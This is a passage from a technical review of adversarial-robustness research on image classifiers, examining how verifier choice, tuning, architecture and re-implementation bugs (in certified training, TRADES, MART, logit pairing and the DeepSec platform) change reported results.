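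The choice of verifier also confounds comparisons between papers. On the same MTL-IBP network, plain IBP certifies 0.62% of the test images, CROWN-IBP bounds certify 23.31%, and the verifier that Mao and colleagues chose certifies 64.41%. Two papers could therefore report results 40 points apart for the same network. The best verifiers differ much less. When Mao and colleagues compared two of them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

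Published figures in this field are usually the best of three runs with different seeds. Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.37 points for MTL-IBP at 2/255. With that spread, the best of three runs would beat the average by about 0.3 points, which is nearly as large as some of the reported improvements.

A quoted number can also be affected by faults in the old code. Mao and colleagues found two such faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. One occurs when a batch is too large for the GPU's memory and the program processes it in pieces. The gradients from the pieces add up correctly, but batch normalisation computes its statistics on each piece separately, so they are noisier than statistics from the whole batch. Mao and colleagues fixed this by computing the statistics on the whole batch first, which takes little extra time.

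The other fault affects updates that combine a loss on clean images with a loss on altered ones. Programs typically used the current batch's statistics for the clean images and a running average for the altered ones, in effect computing the two losses on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues use the same statistics for both. They point out that nobody could have found either fault without reading the code closely, which few researchers have time to do.

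### Retuning six methods

Mao and colleagues put all six methods into one codebase, used the same seven-layer network throughout and searched for better settings. They tried up to seven strengths of a penalty on large weights, four ways of balancing clean and robust loss, and various values of each method's own settings. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they also tried training with a larger allowed change than in the test. They did not try every combination, and they kept some published values that they judged already worked.

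Certified accuracy rose in 26 of 30 cases (six methods on five combinations of data set and ε). These are the results for the four methods described above:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: published | Retuned | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 17.87% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 20.46% | 20.96% |
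| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10, the older methods gained about three points and the newer ones about one, so MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.39 to 8.42 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, CROWN-IBP went from 2.53 points behind SABR to 1.18 ahead. That reversal is less secure than it looks, because CROWN-IBP led by only 0.55 points when Mao and colleagues averaged three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.20.

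The published figure was higher in the remaining four cases. The difference was only 0.01 points for MTL-IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.03 points for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TAPS, which applies IBP to the first part of a network and PGD to the rest, fell from 61.56% to 61.27% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The largest drop was for CROWN-IBP at 8/255, from 33.38% to 32.59%. Mao and colleagues used a faster version of CROWN-IBP that bounds the total loss instead of each class separately, which may explain the drop. A later group found that the slower version generally works better on CIFAR-10.

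The improvement can't in general be divided between tuning and the repair of batch normalisation, because the repair made it possible to tune the balance between clean and robust loss. The two effects can be separated in one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published figure was 93.10%. The published settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so nearly all of the gain came from tuning.

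Some of the other gains came with lower clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any improvement on clean images as a bonus. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell for five of the six methods, including CROWN-IBP, which dropped from 71.52% to 67.60%. CROWN-IBP's three-point gain in certified accuracy therefore comes partly from a different trade-off between certified and clean accuracy.

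### Which leads survived

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carried out a second retuning in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They gave each method 300 trials on each benchmark, using an optimiser that adjusted all the settings together, and compared methods by their best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of by a single result. To rule out their code as the cause of any improvement, they also retrained networks with published settings, and in most cases their figures were similar to those in the original papers.

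They found that some methods in the 2025 benchmark were still under-tuned. The next table shows how the leads in certified accuracy changed. For Kaulen and colleagues, it uses each method's highest certified accuracy among the results they compared with the published ones.

| Lead in certified accuracy | Published | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP over IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
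| MTL-IBP over CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.60 |
| MTL-IBP over IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| MTL-IBP over IBP, Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 |
| SABR over CROWN-IBP, Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 2.53 | −1.18 | 6.66 |

At the small values of ε, MTL-IBP still beat plain IBP after both rounds of tuning. It also still beat CROWN-IBP, but by well under half the published margin. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the published lead was only 0.47 points, and no measurable lead remains after tuning. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below 0.5 points as noise. The best settings found by Mao and colleagues suggest why the methods perform similarly there. MTL-IBP gave the IBP loss 1% of the weight at 2/255 but 50% at 8/255, so it was much closer to plain IBP at the larger ε.

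SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP disappeared in the first retuning and came back larger in the second. Mao and colleagues had mostly kept the published value for the size of SABR's box, while Kaulen and colleagues tuned it along with all the other settings. SABR rose from 20.96% to 28.86%, and CROWN-IBP barely changed. Retuning doesn't settle which method is better if the search leaves out a setting that matters to one of them.

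Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in this field, so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using held-out training images, the results were almost always worse. The table's accuracies are therefore less trustworthy than the leads of one method over another, though methods with more settings may have benefited more from tuning on the test set.

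In ordinary adversarial training, TRADES kept a lead of about two points over PGD-AT under AutoAttack, compared with the 9.6 points first reported under PGD. The evidence on the other methods of that period is weaker. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all of those methods' gains, but they compared their own PGD-AT network with published results. Some of the methods might have regained a lead with a weight decay of 0.0005, as TRADES did.

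## Whether results on an old architecture hold on a new one

The two-point lead that TRADES kept over PGD-AT comes from one architecture, WRN-34-10. On another architecture it might grow, shrink or disappear. In the notation of the first section, the lead of method B over method A is the same on an old architecture a and a new one a′ if

$$R(B,a') - R(A,a') = R(B,a) - R(A,a)$$

For many purposes, it is enough that the better method on the old network is also better on the new one.

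If rankings carry over in this sense, supporters of common-settings comparisons can use a ResNet-18, which takes little compute, and researchers lose little by copying an old model as faithfully as Carlini and Wagner copied their 80% network. If rankings don't carry over, a faithful copy shows what happens on a network that nobody uses any more, and a benchmark on a small network may lead researchers to choose the wrong method for a large one. That would strengthen the case for testing on the best current model, but it would also make the results of such a test harder to generalize, because that model is only one architecture too.

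A new architecture can also raise every method's score by the same amount. The ranking then stays the same, but scores on the new architecture can't be fairly compared with scores quoted from papers that used the old one.

### An old defence on a deeper network

In *Blind Pre-Processing*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) passed each image through a fixed mathematical function before thermometer encoding and assumed that the attacker could not see this step. They tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and retrained plain thermometer encoding on the same network for comparison. With adversarial training, plain thermometer encoding scored 83.6% under attack and the new defence scored 86.61%.

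The claimed figure for the original defence was 80%. Measured against that, the new method's gain would be 6.6 points:

$$86.61 - 80 = \underbrace{(86.61 - 83.60)}_{\text{method: } 3.01} + \underbrace{(83.60 - 80)}_{\text{other changes: } 3.60}$$

More than half of the gain would have nothing to do with the new method. Rakin and colleagues attribute their higher accuracy to "a deeper architecture", which is plausible, but they did not run the original network to check. They also mention a slight change to the attack's strength. Neither score is strong evidence of real robustness, since Athalye and colleagues had already reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 30% with an attack that the secrecy assumption rules out.

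### Transformers and convolutional networks

The vision Transformer was a much larger change of architecture. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, whereas a Transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. By 2021, one group had reported that Transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks, and another that they perform better on images unlike their training data, such as blurred or restyled pictures.

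Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, thought earlier comparisons of CNNs and Transformers were unfair. Researchers usually compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a Transformer that has 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Transformer with 22 million weights, and trained each for 100 epochs on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

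Without adversarial training, DeiT-S looked more robust than ResNet-50 at ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. DeiT-S scored 22.1% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. At the more usual ε of 4/255, both scored zero.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial examples made with a single PGD step. ResNet-50 trained normally, but DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% under five steps of PGD. Its recipe relies on strong augmentation, and images that were both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from. Raising the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs brought DeiT-S to about 44%. These are the results at ε = 4/255:

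| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

ResNet-50 was nine points behind with its usual activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers normally use a smooth alternative called GELU. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU closed the gap.

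Bai and colleagues could not train ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with identical recipes, although they call their setup unified. When they trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's optimiser and light augmentation, it lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under PGD. ResNet-50 collapsed with the Transformer's optimiser. The final comparison therefore matches size, epochs, training attack and activation function, but each network keeps an optimiser that suits it. They also count GELU as part of the Transformer's training recipe, though it is arguably part of the architecture. On that view, the experiment shows that attention brought no advantage against these attacks, while GELU, a much smaller architectural detail, added nine points.

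Training more directly explained another apparent advantage of the transformer DeiT-S, its accuracy under patch attacks. In these attacks, the attacker pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, it reached 49.1%. A second kind of augmentation raised this to 52.4%.

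The gap on shifted data was different. Bai and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, optimisers and augmentations for ResNet-50 and kept the best combination, but it still trailed DeiT-S on all three test sets:

| Network | Difficult natural photos (accuracy) | Restyled images (accuracy) | Corrupted images (error score, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 8.3% | 57.9 |
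| ResNet-50, best recipe | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |

Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap either. Even ResNet-101 trained for 300 epochs did worse on all three, though it has twice as many weights as DeiT-S and about the same clean accuracy. The two architectures are therefore level on one kind of robustness and far apart on another, so results on shifted images can't be used to predict results on adversarial ones.

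### What happened after the tie

Later networks of similar size score much higher than both of these. In *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, Peng and colleagues (2023) list ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack for networks with 22 to 29 million weights. XCiT-S12, a newer Transformer, reaches 41.78%, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with features borrowed from Transformers, reaches 41.60%. Their redesigned ResNet-50 reaches 44.14%. The networks were trained with different recipes, so we can't tell from these figures whether Transformers or convolutional networks are better, but neither family is clearly ahead.

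On CIFAR-10, wide residual networks held the record for longer. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 Transformer with TRADES and 50 million synthetic images. After 2,000 epochs it scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16 whose recipe they had mostly followed. The Transformer has a third as many weights and needs a little over half the computation per image.

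That lead amounts to 62 test images, and part of it comes from tuning. Wu and colleagues found that the Transformer did best with a TRADES penalty weight of 3, whereas 5 had worked best for wide residual networks in earlier studies. With a weight of 5, the Transformer scored 70.98% and its lead was 0.29 points. Their headline result, 74.97%, is higher than the 73.71% of the WRN-94-16 at the top of RobustBench. It comes from a larger Transformer that they trained for 10,000 epochs. The same network scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs. They did not train a wide residual network on the longer schedule, so the schedule's share of the gain is unknown.

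The optimiser mattered far more. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD, the usual choice for convolutional networks, against 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. Switching WRN-28-10 from SGD to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.11 points. Peng and colleagues had the same problem on ImageNet when they trained many architectures with the one-step method FGSM-RS. ConvNeXt-T scored 10.51% under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, while ResNet-50 scored 30.43%, although another team's training recipe had made ConvNeXt-T one of the best networks of its size. Peng and colleagues attributed this to the optimiser, learning rate and augmentation.

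Benchmarks that compare methods under common settings are awkward to extend to new architectures. A recipe that is fair to several methods on ResNet-18 may be useless on a Transformer, so researchers have to tune the settings again for each architecture.

Some studies still compare architectures without matching the training at all. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They conclude that architecture, data quality and training objective matter more than scale. But these factors vary together across published models (for example, the correlation between model size and data size is 0.59). Bai and colleagues had tried to remove this problem.

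### Redesigned residual networks

Architecture can also matter within a single family. A wide residual network has three stages, each made of several blocks. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10 with PGD-AT, using one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. The standard version, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The best version had nine, seven and one, and half as many weights as the standard one. It scored 54.03% under 20 steps of PGD, while the standard version scored 51.43%. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about six points.

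The best designs had a small last stage. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that extra capacity there makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, while the earlier stages need the capacity to learn from attacked images. They built a larger network, WRN-34-R, on this principle and compared it with WRN-34-12, which has about the same number of weights. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored 0.85 points higher with PGD-AT and 1.63 points higher with TRADES.

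But networks with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image and WRN-34-12 only 9.6 billion. In the paper's own TRADES runs, WRN-34-R led WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points, but it led WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R, by only 0.60. About half of the layout's apparent benefit therefore came from matching the networks by number of weights rather than by computation.

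Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore matched their own networks by computation. They trained more than 1,200 networks, varying the depth and width of each stage and the design of the blocks. Deep, narrow networks did better than shallow, wide ones at the same cost. The table compares their final designs with standard networks, all trained with TRADES and averaged over three seeds:

| Computation per image | Standard network | AutoAttack | Redesigned network | AutoAttack |
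|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 billion operations | WRN-28-10 | 51.66% | RobustResNet-A1 | 54.42% |
| About 39 billion operations | WRN-70-16 | 52.80% | RobustResNet-A4 | 56.29% |

The redesign added 2.8 points at the small size and 3.5 at the large one. Using more than seven times the computation on a standard network added only 1.1.

Huang, Lu and colleagues say that architecture can matter as much as the training method, "if not more". With size and training fixed, changing the architecture gave gains of about three points, which is similar to what Pang and colleagues got from a better weight decay and larger than the lead of TRADES over PGD-AT. Past record scores give the claim less support. Among models trained without extra data, the best AutoAttack score rose from 44.04% to 60.07% mainly through better training and larger networks, and the new architecture then raised it to 61.10%.

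Peng and colleagues redesigned residual networks while keeping the number of weights roughly constant. They changed the depth and width of the stages and the first layers, replaced ReLU with the smooth function SiLU, and added squeeze-and-excitation, a component that strengthens some feature channels and weakens others. They report gains of one to three points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and four to nine on ImageNet.

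The redesign's CIFAR-10 gains shrank as the networks and data sets grew. With a million synthetic images, it added 3.45 points to WRN-28-10, 2.88 to WRN-34-12 and 1.31 to WRN-70-16. With 50 million, it added 0.38 to WRN-70-16. Someone who had tested it only on WRN-28-10 with a million images would have expected about nine times the gain it gave at the largest scale.

### Components that help one network and not another

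The benefit of smooth activation functions also did not carry over well to wide networks. Pang and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smooth function, and measured accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Softplus raised accuracy from 53.58% to 54.30% on ResNet-18, lowered it from 56.60% to 56.44% on WRN-34-10, and raised it by 0.27 points on WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as WRN-34-10. With TRADES, it changed the AutoAttack scores of the two wide networks by between −0.4 and +0.1 points. Pang and colleagues infer that smoothness helps most when a network is too small for the task. This is a reasonable guess, but the differences are too small to establish it.

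The contradiction was much larger for GELU, which lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 under PGD by 1.4 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pang and colleagues but raised that of ResNet-50 by 8.0 points in the ImageNet experiments of Bai and colleagues. The network, data set and training recipe all differ between the two, so we can't tell which of them reversed the effect.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that such disagreements were due at least partly to training settings. They chose the best weight decay for each activation function and tested networks of several sizes on three data sets. Smooth functions were mostly no better than ReLU with ordinary adversarial training, but they helped with a more advanced recipe, especially SiLU. The result also depended on whether weight decay applied to the scale and shift values inside batch normalisation. Peng and colleagues exempt those values from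 weight decay, because they consider this the correct implementation, and find that smooth functions help.

Researchers disagree about squeeze-and-excitation as well. Its reduction ratio controls how much it compresses its features. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard version at a ratio of 16 lowered a very large network's accuracy by 0.55 points under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. Peng and colleagues found that the same version and ratio raised WRN-22-10's accuracy by 0.51 points under AutoAttack, while a ratio of 32 lowered it slightly.

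### Whether the order of defences changes

All of this shows that architecture affects scores, but a ranking of defences changes only if architecture affects some defences more than others. Testing that requires several training methods on several networks. Two of the architecture studies contain such results, although neither set out to test it. Both include PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, a variant that gives special treatment to images the network misclassifies. These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, with the first two rows from Huang, Wang and colleagues and the rest from Peng and colleagues:

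| Network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 49.18% | 51.83% | 51.21% |
| WRN-34-R | 50.03% | 53.46% | 52.48% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.97% | 49.91% | 47.17% |
| ResNet-50, redesigned | 50.94% | 51.23% | 49.19% |
| WRN-28-10 | 48.45% | 51.79% | 50.30% |
| WRN-28-10, redesigned | 51.96% | 52.10% | 50.81% |

MART beats PGD-AT by about two points on three of the wide networks, but it loses by 2.8 points on ResNet-50 and by 1.2 on the redesigned WRN-28-10. A paper proposing MART could therefore report a clear success or failure depending on which network it used.

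TRADES is a safer choice. It beats MART on all six networks and never trails PGD-AT by more than 0.06 points. But its lead over PGD-AT varies widely. The lead is 3.3 points on WRN-28-10 and 0.1 on the redesigned version, which has the same number of weights. In Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, redesigning the network instead increased the lead from 2.7 to 3.4 points.

On CIFAR-100, MART ranks first, TRADES second and PGD-AT last on all six networks, though some of the gaps are tiny. The attack can also affect the ranking more than the architecture does. On both WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R, MART ranks first under 20 steps of PGD, but TRADES ranks first under AutoAttack. A researcher with time for only one extra check on these two networks would learn more from trying a stronger attack or another data set than from switching between the networks.

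One-step methods may be more sensitive to architecture. In Teymourian and colleagues' runs, FGSM-RS averaged 28 points higher on PreActResNet-18 than on the nearly identical ResNet-18. With only three seeds, though, the gap could be due to the architecture or to chance in which runs collapsed.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more networks but only two methods. It compares TRADES with standard adversarial training on six data sets, using 40 pre-trained networks that include convolutional, attention-based and mixed designs. Settings were tuned for each configuration rather than shared across architectures. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage was significant in the large models. The CIFAR-10 results above also favor TRADES, and in both cases the size of its lead depends on the network. However, the experiments fine-tune networks on small data sets, and methods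 may rank differently when training starts from random weights.

In certified training, Mao and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on a five-layer network to check whether the gains from their new code and settings depended on the seven-layer network they had been using. The improvements carried over. With MTL-IBP, for example, certified accuracy rose from 91.45% to 92.49%. The two networks also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier could not certify 771 test images for the five-layer IBP network, and 526 of those also failed with the seven-layer one. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 48. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in the images and the training method, which would help explain why the results agree. But both are small convolutional networks of similar design, so the check provides little evidence about whether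 the gains would hold on an architecture as different as a Transformer.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews attacks that use one network to make adversarial examples for another, and notes that attacks that succeed against ordinary models do not always succeed against defended ones. An attack's ranking on an undefended network is therefore weak evidence of how it will rank against defences.

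No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained several defences on both old and new architectures and reported how closely the rankings agree. The nearest in scale is *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and Transformers under one protocol. It needed only one defence because it tested whether adversarial examples made on robust models fool other models more often, which they do. Repeating those runs with TRADES and MART would supply most of the missing comparison, provided that each architecture got settings on which it could train properly. Researchers could already run a smaller test by rerunning Pan and Yao's 21 CIFAR-10 methods on another network that needs about as much compute as ResNet-18, which would take roughly 52 GPU-hours with three seeds.

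## Errors and missing details in re-implemented work

Retraining TRADES or MART on a new network tests those methods only if the new code does what the original code did. Nobody seems to have measured how often re-implementations match the originals. The closest evidence comes from a few that other people examined in detail, many of which had faults serious enough to change a result.

### Weights, code and written descriptions

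A researcher who wants to reproduce earlier work can start from the trained weights, the original code or the paper's description. Starting closer to the original leaves less to guess but also copies more of its mistakes.

| Starting point | What carries over | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The exact network, including the effects of its random seed | Wrong scaling of the colour values, or a wrong software mode, when loading the network |
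| Original code | Most settings, including ones missing from the paper | Newer library versions with different defaults; bugs in the original |
| Written description | Whatever the paper states | Guesses about missing settings; misreadings; new bugs |

In all three cases, the attack used for the test can also contain errors.

Running a defence's original code can reproduce its errors, as *Sabre*, a defence from 2024, shows. Its paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the evaluation code contained a bug, and correcting one line lowered robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers then added a component that their paper had not described, and the new version contained a second bug. The code also no longer matched the paper, so a re-implementation could not follow both.

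New code written from a paper's description will not contain the original code's faulty lines, so a mismatch between the two programs can reveal a bug. But the mismatch may also come from a detail that the paper left out or misprinted, such as the momentum value, which differs between the distillation paper and Carlini and Wagner's re-implementation. Someone has to read the original code to find the cause, which is how Mao and colleagues discovered the batch-normalisation faults in certified training.

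### A copy of adversarial logit pairing

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, re-implemented adversarial logit pairing from its published settings. This defence trains a network on clean and altered images together and penalises differences between the logits for an image and its altered copy. The original paper reported 30.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-101, against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

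Xie and Yuille used the published settings, except for 48 GPUs instead of 50, and their copy got 38.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, about 8 points above the original's 30.2%. They suspected that the attacks explained the difference, because the 30.2% was measured against a suite of eight attacks that included ten-step PGD. If an image counted as correct only when the network classified it correctly under all eight, accuracy against the suite could not be higher than accuracy against PGD alone. But Xie and Yuille could not run the suite, because its settings were described too vaguely. The 8 points could come from the other seven attacks, a difference between the networks, or both.

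The re-implemented model was still good enough to support a less precise conclusion, that logit pairing gives little protection against strong attacks. Its accuracy fell to 2.1% under 2,000 steps of PGD, and an independent study had already reported 0% for logit pairing.

Xie and Yuille's own version of the defence scored 23.0% under the same 2,000-step attack. It differed from the published version in seven settings, so they switched from the published settings to their own one at a time. The first change, to the learning rate, raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 38.1% to 47.0%. After six changes, which also covered the optimiser, the training attack's starting point, the number of GPUs and the network, accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was still only 3.3%. The last change, which raised the number of steps in the training attack from 10 to 30, added 19.7 points under the 2,000-step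 attack but only 1.5 points under ten-step PGD. A researcher who checked a re-implementation with ten-step PGD could easily have missed the setting that mattered most under the stronger attack.

The 23.0% does not rescue logit pairing, because most of it has nothing to do with the pairing. Xie and Yuille also trained networks without the penalty, and networks that saw only altered images. These are the accuracies for ResNet-152 under 2,000 steps of PGD:

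| Steps in the training attack | Clean and altered images | The same, with logit pairing | Altered images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 23.0% | 39.2% |

Pairing never added more than 5.6 points. Leaving out the clean images added at least 18.

### The DeepSec dispute

A dispute over a much larger set of re-implementations also concerned clean images in the training data. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) re-implemented many attacks and defences for *DEEPSEC*, a platform meant to compare them through one interface. It covered 16 attacks and 13 defended models, according to *AttackBench* (2024), a later benchmark of attacks. The results appeared at a major computer security conference.

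Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found that several attacks succeeded much less often in DeepSec than they should have. These are the figures for MNIST:

| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | 30.4% | 66%, with Carlini's code on DeepSec's network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, with the attack library CleverHans |
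| BIM (a repeated version of FGSM) | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |

The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both programs attacked the same network. Chance can't explain the gap. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8, so 66% is almost five standard deviations away. The variation between runs is also a problem because DeepSec reported no error bars, and many of its attacks differed by less than that standard deviation.

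Carlini also found that DeepSec's version of PGD-AT differed from the original method in three ways. It trained on clean images as well as altered ones, used a small network, and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83 on MNIST. Carlini thought these differences might explain why DeepSec had ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD-AT, which contradicted earlier results.

In a public GitHub thread, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), DeepSec's developers admitted that they had "carelessly mixed" clean and altered images and promised a fix. They argued that the mistake should not weaken the defence, because a clean image is itself one of the allowed inputs. Mądry replied in the thread that his group had found such mixtures less robust. Xie and Yuille's results later that year supported his claim. Their accuracy under attack was 20.9% when they trained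 on the mixture and 39.2% when they trained on altered images only. However, they traced most of that loss to batch normalisation, and the mixture reached 38.3% when they gave clean and altered images separate normalisation layers. The damage in DeepSec may therefore depend on the networks it used.

The developers said the small network and short training were deliberate. They had given every defence the same architecture and settings as the undefended model because they thought it unfair to compare defences on different architectures. Carlini objected that the need for a large network was one of the three main claims in the PGD-AT paper, so a version with a small network should not be called PGD-AT. Mądry accepted that a fixed architecture and training length could be fair if researchers retuned the other settings to suit them.

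DeepSec's developers were describing a comparison under common settings, which is a legitimate design. It could show how adversarial training performs on a small network with little training, but not that the method of Mądry and colleagues was worse than the simpler one, because nobody had run that method.

### What DeepSec tested

Even with error-free re-implementations, DeepSec's results would have supported a narrower claim than its conclusions suggested. Its developers made adversarial images on undefended networks and then showed the same images to each defended network. In another thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), they pointed out that their paper had stated the assumption that the attacker knows the original network but not the defence. Carlini agreed that it is useful to test whether attacks carry over from one network to another, but the paper's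 conclusions did not repeat the restriction. A conference speaker had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that existing defences work against attackers with full knowledge of them.

The design also distorted comparisons between attacks, because DeepSec tested defended networks only on images that had fooled the undefended one. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack LLC had fooled the undefended network with 134 of 1,000 images, and a repeated version, ILLC, with all 1,000. Against PGD-AT, LLC then had a success rate of 39% and ILLC only 16.3%. But that is about 52 images for LLC and 163 for ILLC, so ILLC fooled the defended network about three times as often despite its lower success rate.

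An unfinished draft of Carlini's critique adds details that would cause problems for anyone trying to reproduce DeepSec itself. For one attack, the paper's table gives ε as 0.05, but the suggested value in the code's instructions is 0.1. The table also omits the number of steps for the gradient-based attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, the code runs five rounds of search for the constant c, while the original runs ten. The paper does not mention this change, which Carlini expected to have little effect.

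Carlini found a significant flaw in each of the five *DEEPSEC* implementations he checked, four attacks and one defence. This doesn't give a reliable error rate for the rest, because he seems to have started with results that contradicted earlier work. But the developers could have compared their code with CleverHans, which already contained correct versions of all five. Their project page mentions restructured code but lists no corrections. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the code to 21 May 2019 and lists 15 reported issues as still open.

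### Keeping the original weights

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues set out to avoid DeepSec's implementation errors. They chose 16 models whose code and trained weights were public, including two undefended ones, and ran 15 attacks on them. They also remeasured clean accuracy and got 87.3% for PGD-AT and 84.9% for TRADES, matching the original papers. TRADES scored 56.8% under BIM, close to the 56.61% that Zhang and colleagues had reported under PGD, a very similar attack. Agreement this close would be hard to get from a retrained copy.

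However, using a model's original weights also means keeping its original architecture and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark includes DeepDefense on a five-layer network and TRADES on WRN-34-10. At ε = 8/255, DeepDefense scored 0.0% under BIM, 56.8 points behind TRADES, but we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the defence rather than the network. The threat models differ too. Convex, a certified defence trained for changes of up to 2/255, scored 34.3% in the same test at 8/255. Dong and colleagues list these differences, but removing them would require retraining the models.

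PGD-AT and TRADES share an architecture, but TRADES was ahead at ε = 0.05 and behind at ε = 0.15. Neither network was a re-implementation, so a mistake in copying the defences can't explain the reversal, though differences in their training settings might.

A badly written attack can also distort results, even when researchers test a defence with its original weights. Dong and colleagues wrote their own attack platform, used the same attack settings for every defence, and left the effect of those settings to future work.

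### The same attack in different libraries

Researchers usually download attacks from a library instead of writing them. *AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' own developers. Each implementation may make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. For each image, the benchmark finds the smallest change from any implementation that fooled the network. It uses these changes to plot a curve of the lowest known accuracy at each size of change. An implementation scores 100% on a network if its curve matches this one, and its final score is the average over several networks.

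APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, scored very differently depending on where the code came from. In the table, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixel values.

| Data set and measure of change | Original code | Library copy | Difference found in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% | 26% (ART) | One random start in the original, five in the copy |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 36.2% | 95.9% (AdvLib) | Cross-entropy in the original, the ratio of logit gaps in the copy |
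| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 39.1% | 97% (AdvLib) | As above |

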